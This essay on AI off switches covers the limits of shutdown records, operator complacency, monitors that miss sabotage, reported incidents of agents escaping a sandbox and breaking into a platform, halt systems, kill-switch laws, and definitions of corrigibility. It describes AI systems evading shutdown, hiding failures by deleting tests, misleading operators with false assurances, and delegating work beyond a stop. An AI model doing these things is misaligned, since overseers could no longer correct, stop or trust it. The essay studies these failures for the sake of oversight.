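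Even perfect operators can learn little about the risk of rare catastrophes from a record without shutdowns unless it is very long. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each session has a 99% chance of completing 10,000 sessions without one. If operators initially thought there was a 10% chance that they had such a system, and otherwise expected a safe one, 10,000 sessions without a catastrophe should lower that estimate only to 9.9%. Yet if they do have such a system and it handles ten million sessions a year, it would cause about ten catastrophes a year on average. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million sessions without a catastrophe.

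When a failure is ordinary, operators can learn from the first shutdown and repair the system. If the first failure is a catastrophe, the record reveals the problem too late to prevent it. Tracking more frequent warning signs can help. Hard braking, for example, happens more often than fatal crashes, so a change in its rate shows up sooner. But someone first has to establish that the warning sign and the catastrophe have the same causes. A system might make fewer small errors after an update and still have the same rare, serious fault.

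Some catastrophes can also happen only under conditions that have not yet arisen. An AI system that would misuse access to a company's payment system cannot do so before it has that access. Ten thousand sessions without access are therefore no evidence of how the system would use that access. The rule of three applies to repeated trials under the same conditions, and operators have no trials with access.

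California's new rules require 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company that completed those miles without a crash could rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above 6,000 per 100 million miles. That is about 30 times the rate of reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers. The state therefore also requires manufacturers to provide a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe, and to describe the evidence behind it.

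## Whether operators notice, press and stop the harm in time

Whether a system's record shows any shutdowns depends on the people who could have ended its runs. They have to notice a failure and decide to press the off switch, and the press has to take effect before the damage spreads. Some of these steps can be fast and others slow, as happened when an OpenAI agent got online from a training sandbox in September 2026. The agent was doing a training task that involved searching, and it used a fault in the sandbox's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The agent ran for two and a half hours, so most of that time passed after the review began.

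### Watching a machine that usually works

In that case a monitoring system did the watching. People are much worse at it, especially when the machine is reliable. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks people do badly and then leave people to watch for faults, which they also do badly. She cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than the operator, even an attentive operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

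In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people catch an automated system's failures. Volunteers in a flight simulation did some tasks by hand while also monitoring an automated system that watched the engines. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were catching far fewer failures than the others. When volunteers had no other tasks, they caught failures efficiently under both conditions. An operator's performance when testing one AI agent with full attention may therefore be a poor guide to how the same operator will perform a month later, with six agents running and a report to write. The laboratory task was also easier in one respect, because an engine reading is either normal or not, while a plausible paragraph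 of legal advice may take an hour to check.

The usual remedy is an alarm, but Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. Anthropic has tested an AI monitor that watches other AI systems for sabotage, using 40 simulated attacks and ten trials. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the monitor missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught 8 of the 40 every time. It caught the remaining 12 in between one and nine trials, so a single check would catch between 23% and 47% of the attacks on average. Running the monitor again helps catch those 12, but not the 20 it never caught. The attacks were deliberately difficult, and the monitor may do better with ordinary mistakes. But an operator who has tested it only on ordinary mistakes doesn't know how often it would catch sabotage.

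In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal service failed on 4 July, and staff began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it already knew about the incident when it overhauled that system.

### Slow, scattered and hidden harm

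Harm that builds up slowly may never set off an alarm. If a coding agent made a program slightly harder to maintain with every change, the engineers would have no reason to stop it on any particular day, but a year later all their work would be slower.

Other harm is easy to see in total but invisible to each person it affects. If a hiring system unfairly rejects one qualified applicant in fifty, each of those applicants sees one ordinary rejection, and the employer sees the people it hired. Somebody has to collect and compare the decisions to notice the problem. OpenAI does something similar for misuse of its released models. As 日本時事新聞 describes, AI agents and human reviewers look for harmful activity after the event, and they can combine information from several accounts that would each look harmless alone. This can find patterns that live monitoring misses, but only once some of the harm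 has happened.

Operators are even less likely to notice harm that a system conceals. One defence is to read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat, and OpenAI tests models for this during training and before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. That expense gives a company with thin margins a reason to monitor only part of what its systems do. Its operators would then see fewer failures even though the systems had not improved.

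### When interruptions rise

More interruptions can be a sign of better supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people interrupted Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. A turn is the work the agent does after a message from the user. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in around 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking permission more often. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

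These figures are consistent because new and experienced users supervise differently. New users tend to approve each action beforehand, so they can refuse a bad command and have less need to interrupt one. Experienced users more often let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. Suppose the agent goes wrong in one turn out of ten for both groups. If new users interrupt half of those turns and experienced users interrupt nine tenths, the interruption rates are 5% and 9% for the same agent. Judged by interruptions, the agent would look almost twice as bad with experienced users, even though they catch more of its mistakes.

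Experienced users may also interrupt more often because they set harder tasks, and people who found the agent useless probably stopped using it before they became experienced. The interruption figures can't separate these explanations.

Operators may also interrupt a system less often because it has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Without the success rate, the drop in interventions could equally have meant that staff had stopped paying attention.

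### The price of pressing

Operators who notice a failure may still leave the system on. Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial. A shutdown disrupts operations and puts the operator at a competitive disadvantage. It can also embarrass the person who orders it, who has to explain the interruption to customers and may have recommended the system.

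A simple calculation shows how far these costs can delay a press. Let $c$ be the cost of stopping, $H$ the harm that a stop would prevent if the system really is failing, and $q$ the chance that it is. Stopping is worth its cost when

$$qH > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{c}{H}.$$

Suppose it costs a company $200,000 to stop a fleet of agents for a day, and a real fault would do $10 million of damage. To minimize everyone's combined losses, the company should stop the fleet once the chance of a fault passes 2%. But if customers and strangers would bear all but $1 million of the damage, stopping saves the company money only once the chance passes 20%. Between 2% and 20%, leaving the fleet on saves the company money on average but increases the combined losses. A legal duty to pay for the damage would narrow that range, provided the victims could trace the harm to the agents.

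Even a company that counted everyone's losses would violate the "press" premise. If it usually stops the fleet when it puts the chance that something is wrong at just above 2%, about 49 of every 50 stops will interrupt a fleet with nothing wrong. This is a sensible way to use the switch as a control, but it fills the log with presses that are poor evidence of failure, as precautionary takeovers did in California's disengagement reports.

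Companies do sometimes pause work on their models even though it sets them back. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its newest model for release, and it held back its largest planned training run. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated how the agent had got online. These pauses are evidence that competition does not always keep companies from pressing the switch. Both followed the July break-in, though, when the danger of carrying on was unusually easy to see. The September pause also covered models other than the one that had reached the internet, so a log of presses would record a shutdown against systems that had not caused the incident.

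Operators also stop safe systems for reasons unrelated to risk. A company may retire a good model because a newer one costs less to run or because the company needs the chips. A government might suspend a system during a dispute with its developer.

### Deciding before the alarm goes off

Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told Hall that people would have to decide when to switch a system off, perhaps before they had all the information. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thinks companies therefore need to decide in advance how they will respond to alerts. Otherwise they will be arguing about whether an alert is serious while the system is still running.

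OpenAI has such a rule. Axios reports that once the company's monitor alerts staff, they must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. If they are unsure, they must pause it even without proof that the system is failing. With the September timings, the rule would lead to a pause less than 50 minutes after the agent's first outside question, about a third of the time OpenAI took.

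OpenAI automates the decision to stop for some events. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system calls the security team and stops the work. Refineries and chemical plants have long used similar automatic shutdowns. They suit events that are easy to define and almost always bad. It is much harder to write a shutdown rule for bad advice or an unfair hiring decision.

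Outside the research environment, the customer may be the person who decides whether a model's work continues. OpenAI describes a monitor for long tasks that follows all of a model's work, pauses the session if the model seems to be getting round a restriction, and alerts the user. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Users know what they asked for, so they may recognise a false alarm faster than OpenAI could. But they also want the task finished, and repeated false alarms could lead them to resume the work without reading the alert.

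### What a press can stop

Pressing an off switch cannot stop harm beyond the switch's reach. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes several levels where people can intervene, from the power supply and chips up to the software and network connections that let a system act. It was written by researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, and came out in November 2026. Each level has an owner who can carry out the stop, and that owner may not be the company that developed the AI. Stops at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

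For an operator, the practical differences look roughly like this.

| What stops | Who can usually stop it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One process or session | The user or the operator's staff | Other sessions with the same model |
| One account | The company hosting the model | The same person's work under another account |
| All hosted copies of a model | The developer and any other hosts | Copies on machines they don't control |
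| Work the system has delegated | Whoever runs each program or service involved | Anything nobody has traced |
| A data centre | Its owner or the power company | Copies in other data centres |

The broader stops also do more damage. Cutting power to a data centre may end an incident, but it also shuts down every unrelated service in the building, perhaps including a hospital's records system. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore ask for the least disruptive action that will halt the incident. To choose it, operators need to know where the incident comes from, who owns the relevant switch and how they will check that the stop worked. They may know very little of this if an agent has escaped unnoticed.

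Stopping an agent may not stop work it has handed to other systems. An agent asked to run a sales campaign might schedule a thousand emails and start a program on a rented server. Ending the agent's session leaves the emails in the queue and the program running. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" to deal with this problem. It can halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Blocking credentials should work well for services that check them each time, but it can't recall a sent email or stop a program that no longer needs the agent's login.

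### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system for the company's research computers. The system is connected to every job in which a research model produces output, including training and evaluation, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the system among the company's safety measures.

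Control Room acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if researchers have not written a stop command into their own programs. Before producing output, those computers check that a job has permission to continue. They store the answer for a short time, which causes the delay that OpenAI is trying to reduce to zero. If Control Room fails, the output stops too, so an attacker or a model could not keep a job going by crashing Control Room.

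Nitzberg has suggested a similar principle for hardware, in which every chip in a data centre would need a message each minute to keep working. This would remove the danger of a stop order getting lost, because the chip would stop when no message arrived. A chip that kept running would show that a person or program had sent the message. If a program sent it automatically, operators still could not tell from this whether the system was doing well.

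The 35-second halt begins only when somebody decides to intervene. If detection and the decision take 48 minutes, the halt is about 1% of the total time, so making it instantaneous would hardly change the result. The halt time matters much more when a stop is automatic or a system acts very quickly. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A group of that size would take 35,000 actions before the halt took full effect if each agent acted once every ten seconds.

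### Acts and copies that nobody can recall

Most of those actions might be harmless, such as opening a file. But a payment can leave an account in a second, and a password stays public after the agent that published it has stopped. The off switch can prevent harms like these only if operators press it before the agent acts. Operators can hold large payments for an hour or require a person's approval before an agent deletes a backup. OpenAI asks staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to turn on a check that identifies risky-looking operations and sends them back to the user. Such checks also slow down harmless actions, so operators have to choose which actions to delay. If they choose well, a fast and complete shutdown becomes less important, because the worst actions will still be on hold when operators shut the system down.

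Pressing the off switch is also too late to stop every copy of a model once other people have its weights. These are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them, along with suitable software and enough computing power, can run the model. A developer that has published the weights can shut down its own service and remove the download, but it cannot switch off the copies on other people's machines. The same is true if someone steals the weights of a closed model. The developer's log would show a successful shutdown while a harmful copy kept running elsewhere.

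Switches at other levels could still reach some of these copies. Vermeer points out that a local cutoff can be as simple as unplugging a cable, and thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. But defenders have to know where the system is running, and Vermeer calls a global stop almost impossible. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop a model without anyone having to find it. According to Axios, versions of this technology exist but would need strengthening against determined attempts to get round them, and governments would have to ensure that all cutting-edge chips included it. Older chips without the mechanism would not be affected.

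### Laws about switches and laws about evidence

Several governments have considered requiring off switches. A law can require a company to be able to stop its system, and also to gather evidence about when it should. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would mainly require the ability to stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in mid-September and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

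The bill would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to require large AI companies to maintain the means to stop a model's output, suspend particular accounts, end all user access and shut the system down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it defies an emergency order.

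The requirements for evidence are weaker. A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but the bill does not require the company to monitor its systems for such incidents, so a company that monitors less may have less to report. The Secretary would have to consider requiring a graduated response, such as slowing a system down or restricting one of its abilities, when there is evidence of a credible risk, but could decide not to require one.

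*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. But under the bill's text, the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred. This makes the order less useful for prevention, though it could still come before any injury. Covered incidents include at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage from unintended behaviour, but also interference with a lawful shutdown and concealment from a monitor. The definition excludes events during structured testing, so a company might dispute whether an escape during a test counted.

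An order could also stop a safe system for some time. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to court. The bill provides for better records than a log of switch presses alone, because the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, and the government would have to verify that the company had carried out the order.

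The bill's only provision on open weights is that, when updating the definitions of who and what the law covers, the Secretary should consider how companies make weights available. The initial definition covers companies that provide a system through a hosted service, a programming interface or a "similar mechanism". A company that only published weights for download might fall outside it, and could not shut down copies that others had downloaded in any case.

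California has gone further on evidence, though mostly in proposals. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order did not require AI companies to have a kill switch. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists an emergency shutoff among the proposals for a group of experts to consider, along with independent reviewers placed inside AI companies. The order also requires state agencies to speed up work under two new laws, which create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a state register of AI auditors.

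The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for verified shutdown procedures and for state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and more reporting of safety incidents. Officials could use the test results and incident reports to decide when to shut a system down, which they could not do from the ability to shut it down alone. Companies have no duty to follow the recommendations unless California turns them into law.

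Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The headline quotes the objection that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". A British switch might not stop a system running on American computers, but this is a weaker argument against monitoring, because British operators could still use evidence about a foreign system to decide whether to connect it to their own networks. The rejected proposal leaves Britain with no new duty to provide a switch or to monitor systems.

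In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Missing evidence would then be a reason to stop, even if nobody had seen the system fail. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now, because AI systems show new and complex behaviour at each level of ability, which makes safety cases harder to build for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

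## Interruptible, shutdownable, corrigible and under human control

A fast switch and an alert operator are of little use if the system ignores the switch, misleads the operator or has already passed its work to another program. Researchers have defined several properties related to shutdown, and a system can easily have one without the others.

Interruptibility is the least demanding of these properties. Operators can stop an interruptible system partway through its work and let it resume later, as the safety driver did with the car that learned to stay in its lane. Researchers who study learning systems often use the word more strictly, for a system that does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

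### Stopping when people want it to stop

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is shutdownable. It almost certainly has no information about the people who could stop it, and it cannot hinder them, so whether it stops depends only on what they want. If an agent knows about its off switch and can interfere with it, whether it stops also depends on its goals. Such an agent could disable the switch, copy itself to another server, or make promises and threats.

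Thornley describes the design problem with three conditions. The agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, it must not try to prevent or cause the press, and it must otherwise pursue goals competently. The third condition rules out agents that meet the first two by doing nothing, such as a warehouse robot that never leaves its charging bay. It is included because developers who could make an agent safe only by making it useless might build a useful, unsafe one instead.

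In Thornley's model, an agent that leaves the button alone expects it to be pressed with some probability. Preventing a press means acting to lower that probability, and causing one means acting to raise it. The ban on both is close to the premise "independence". Thornley's theorems suggest that agents with some innocent-looking preferences will often break the ban.

Thorstad proposes a looser version of these conditions. Only in stated circumstances must the agent stop on request and not try to prevent the request, since stopping may be right in some situations and wrong in others. A request can take any form, including a typed message or the press of a button. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. If an agent discovered that hackers had taken over its account and urged its operators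 to stop it, it would satisfy Thorstad's conditions but arguably break Thornley's.

Thorstad is interested in circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. An agent could resist shutdown during a maths exercise and still meet a requirement limited to them. That limit is reasonable for judging whether AI threatens human survival, but it makes a poor rule for training. Nobody can safely stage such circumstances, and an agent heading for a catastrophe by mistake may not recognise the danger. An operator who wants a system to stop in an emergency has good reason to want it to stop in ordinary use too.

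### The four conditions of corrigibility

A corrigible system does more than stop. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out four conditions in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault;
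- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates other systems.

An agent could meet all three of Thornley's conditions and still do nothing when a cleaner accidentally unplugs its shutdown button. A corrigible agent would plug the button back in or tell someone. It would also let its programmers rewrite it, which is a much larger concession than letting them switch it off.

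A corrigible agent must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers, so corrigibility depends partly on the agent's intentions, which are hard to observe. An agent might send its programmers the same misleading message by mistake or deliberately.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* avoids this difficulty by defining control in terms of a system's behavior and its consequences, so an evaluator can test for it without examining the system's inner workings. The paper's running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some users benefit from the conversation, and others would be better off ending it. The chatbot can influence whether a user tells it to stop and can also decide whether to comply.

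$H=0$ means the human requests shutdown, and $S=0$ means the system and any agents it has created have shut down. $U$ is the human's utility, and $U_{S=0}$ is what it would be if the system shut down. Carey and Everitt require three conditions.

Obedience means that a request always produces a complete shutdown:

$$P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ means that someone requests shutdown regardless of what the system did beforehand. Without this condition, a chatbot that prevented every user from requesting shutdown would pass the test.

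Vigilance is about the human. Let $i$ be the information the human has. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever that information implies that letting the system continue would be worse than stopping it:

$$E[U \mid i] < E[U_{S=0} \mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0.$$

A vigilant human may also stop the system unnecessarily, and someone who always stopped it would count as vigilant. The system has to act in ways that ensure the human is vigilant, so it cannot, for example, hide a reason it should be stopped.

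Caution means that a shutdown does no harm on average, with 0 as the neutral level of utility:

$$E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

Carey and Everitt call a system that meets all three conditions shutdown instructable, and prove that it benefits the human on average:

$$E[U] \ge E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

The first inequality follows from obedience and vigilance. When the human's information implies that continuing would be worse than stopping, the human requests shutdown and the system complies, so the result is the same as under shutdown. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. On average, then, the human is no worse off than if the system had always shut down. The second inequality follows from caution.

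A chatbot can obey every request to stop and still leave its users worse off on average, if it persuades them not to make that request. Suppose a conversation is worth 1 to half of its users and −2 to the other half, and ending it is worth 0. If the chatbot lets users make up their own minds and stops on request, the expected utility is 0.5. If it persuades everyone to stay, the expected utility is −0.5.

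Even when the system is obedient and the operator is vigilant, the result can still be bad for the human. Suppose a power-grid controller does damage worth −3 if it keeps running and causes a blackout worth −10 if it stops. A vigilant operator has no reason to stop it. The operator is no worse off than under shutdown, but still loses 3. Caution prevents a system from keeping itself running by becoming indispensable in this way.

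In the favourable case where the human is vigilant, the absence of a shutdown request means that continuing was no worse than stopping, as far as the human could tell.

Shutdown instructability still permits some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure is valuable enough, a vigilant human would let the agent continue. Whether a system has the property also depends on the particular human supervising it, so a model that qualifies with an expert supervisor may not qualify with a tired one.

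It is also hard to build. Vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility, and a developer who knew that utility could simply train the system to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the human and training the system to favour actions with small or reversible effects. But the theorem requires the human to be vigilant with probability one, which nobody can guarantee.

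### When people change their minds

Constant supervision is expensive, so a developer might prefer a system that stops by itself when it should. Carey and Everitt call a system shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the human's information implies that continuing would be worse, even if nobody asks it to. If the system is also cautious, it benefits the human on average.

Such a system can defy its users' instructions. One version of the chatbot is shutdown aligned even though it manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they request, which in the example happens to match their real preferences. If a user came to care only about the chatbot's obedience, the same behaviour would be worth −1 to that user, while shutting down would be worth 0.

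Non-obstruction is meant to exclude cases like this. A system is non-obstructive over a stated range of changes of mind if, after any of them, the human would do at least as well with the system as under shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is non-obstructive over all changes that leave the human's vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. If a system lapses even once in either, there is some set of values under which the human would have done better to switch it off.

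Under some conditions, though, shutdown alignment does require following requests. Suppose a cautious system can reliably shut itself down, does not do so indiscriminately, and cannot rule out that the human would be better off if it stopped. Then the only way for it to always stop when it should is to ensure that the human is vigilant and to obey the human's shutdown requests. This is weaker than the obedience defined above, because it does not cover requests that the human would never have made.

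Thornley argues that changes of mind matter in practice because developers might build an AI that serves what people want today and then find it hard to redirect when those wants change. With a working shutdown button, they could switch it off and build another.

### Four systems under each definition

The definitions disagree about some ordinary cases. Take four systems, each with attentive operators who understand it unless it misleads them:

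- a harmless game-playing program that has no information about its off switch;
- a grid controller that reports any fault in its switch and stops immediately on request, causing a blackout;
- an agent that stops on request but leaves harmful programs running on other people's servers;
- an agent that would stop on request, but uses false assurances to talk its operator out of a request that the operator ought to make.

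| Definition | Game player | Grid controller | Delegating agent | Persuasive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdownable | Yes | Yes | Yes, though its work continues | Arguably, since the operator no longer wants it to stop |
| Thornley's three conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thorstad's conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, in the stated circumstances |
| Corrigible | No, it would ignore a broken switch | Yes | No | No |
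| Shutdown instructable | Yes | No, stopping does harm | No | No |
| Shutdown aligned | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Non-obstructive | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The delegating agent passes Thornley's and Thorstad's conditions because they concern only the agent itself. Both philosophers know that corrigibility covers more and have chosen a narrower problem. The narrower version is risky for an operator because modern agents routinely start other programs. Carey and Everitt's definitions avoid this risk because $S$ covers those programs too.

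Only shutdown instructability excludes the grid controller. Carey and Everitt think a system shutting down should ideally end its influence on the world and hand control back responsibly. A better controller would therefore pass the grid to engineers before it stopped. But a system that may delay a stop for safety could use safety as a pretext to keep running. Its operators could reduce this risk by setting the handover procedure and a time limit in advance.

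The persuasive agent fails because its assurances are false. If the operator had misread a gauge and the agent pointed this out, the operator might rightly decide not to press the off switch, and the agent would have helped the operator be vigilant. Thornley's model does not separate these cases as clearly, because a truthful warning and a lie can lower the probability of a press by the same amount. Using the model therefore also requires a judgement about whether the agent is challenging human control.

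### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers have to draw the same line between honest objection and interference when they describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's final authority on what it wants from its Claude models, gives highest priority to Claude not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, including a decision to shut it down. Anthropic compares Claude to a conscientious objector. Claude may express strong disagreement through legitimate channels, and it does not have to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent. But it may not lie, sabotage work or try to copy itself out of Anthropic's control, even to prevent someone with the appropriate authority from stopping an action or pausing the model.

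On 29 October 2026, OpenAI added a similar rule to its Model Spec, the public guidelines for how its GPT models should behave. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), GPT must remain corrigible, cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and obey instructions to pause or abandon a task. It may not hide relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. If it disagrees with an authorised decision, it should raise its concerns through a legitimate channel where one exists. The rule has the Spec's highest rank, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. The previous version, from August, already prohibited the model from making escaping shutdown a goal, but had no separate principle about cooperating with oversight.

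Both companies therefore allow a model to object to a stop but not to act against one. They differ more in how much help they expect, since OpenAI asks for active cooperation while Anthropic lets Claude refuse some work as long as it does not resist. This hardly matters for a simple shutdown, which operators can usually carry out themselves, but it could matter if they wanted the model's help in training a successor for a purpose the model objected to.

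OpenAI's rules also cover some of the cases in the table. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that GPT should not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden work. GPT also has to support human control of future models, not just of itself, which resembles the fourth condition of corrigibility. And it should normally treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a test. OpenAI's reason is that tests measure a model's safety properly only if the model behaves the same way in training, evaluation and use.

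These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, which it wrote for its main general-access models, so some specialised models do not fully fit it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Only experiments can show how often a model stops when told to.

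### Who holds the switch

A system that obeys every stop order serves whoever can give one, such as a manager who wants to end an AI audit before it uncovers a fraud, or a government that wants to silence a service its critics use. Thornley sets the issue aside by assuming that all humans want the same things, while acknowledging that this is false. Carey and Everitt think designers must sometimes limit users' control because people in control may make harmful requests. They suggest that control through a democratic process might be better, though it could also produce bad requests.

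Anthropic and OpenAI try to deal with the problem by asking models to defer to "legitimate" or authorised decisions. But somebody has to judge whether a decision is legitimate. If the model is the judge, it can resist being stopped by concluding that its operators have lost their authority. A model with poor judgement or bad aims might conclude this when it most needs to be stopped.

One reply is that the power to stop a system is much smaller than the power to direct it. A thief who steals a model can do great damage if it obeys orders to write malware, but gains little by switching it off. A model can therefore refuse harmful work from anybody and still accept being switched off. Anthropic's idea of a model as a conscientious objector roughly fits this pattern, and OpenAI's Spec has red lines against uses such as terrorism and mass surveillance. The reply is weaker for corrigibility as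 a whole, because a person who can retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals. It is also weaker where people depend on the system, as they do on a power grid.

Plain deference also makes resistance easier to interpret. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution*, a commenter argues that if developers give a system complicated goals, they can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning. If a system trained simply to accept being stopped resists, something has gone wrong, but one trained to pursue the greater good may be malfunctioning or may have found a good reason to resist, and its operators would have to work out which while it was still running.

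OpenAI is also wary of training its models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it argues that this would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Together, these replies make a good case for building systems that let the people in control stop them. They are a much weaker case for giving those people every other power over the system, and they don't settle who should be in control, which is left to laws and institutions.

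An AI system may have nobody left to control it. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, Harms (2026) imagines a corrigible agent that watches the one person it answers to die. Harms used to think the agent should leave a note, finish any order it was already carrying out and shut down, unless that person had named a successor. Harms now thinks it would be more corrigible for the agent to stop acting on the world but continue to observe and think. If it was wrong about the death, people could correct it more easily if it could still listen.

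## Why a system might avoid being switched off

The agent Harms imagines stops acting because its designers made it corrigible. A system without that design may have a reason to keep its operators from stopping it, in which case the premise "independence" fails. The reason can come from how operators score the system or from goals unrelated to the switch.

### Three ways to avoid a press

If operators take the off-switch assumption literally and reward a system for every day without a shutdown, the system can raise its score by failing less often, by making its failures harder to notice, or by interfering with operators' use of the switch. A coding agent that has broken a program might repair it, delete the test that would have exposed the fault, or tell the engineer that stopping now would corrupt the database.

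Failing less often and hiding failures can leave identical records. If a system fails in 2% of sessions and half of its failures lead operators to press the off switch, they press it in 1% of sessions. Halving the failures lowers that to 0.5%, and so does hiding half of them. The rate also falls to 0.5% if the system fails twice as often, in 4% of sessions, but only one failure in eight leads to a press. The record shows the same improvement in all three cases, even though the system in the last case does twice as much harm as before.

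Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent rewarded for keeping the number of visible unwatered tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Similarly, an agent scored on how rarely its operators press the off switch would do better to obscure their view.

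A system can learn to avoid being switched off without valuing its own survival. A learning algorithm reinforces whatever behavior preceded a good score, whether that was working carefully or deleting a test. But the system needs an opportunity to learn anything other than the intended task. A robot arm that sorts parcels in front of an attentive operator, with no access to the logs or the switch, can do little to raise its score except sort better. An agent that writes its own progress reports has more options, and if nobody checks the reports, hiding a fault may be much easier than fixing it.

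### The argument from instrumental convergence

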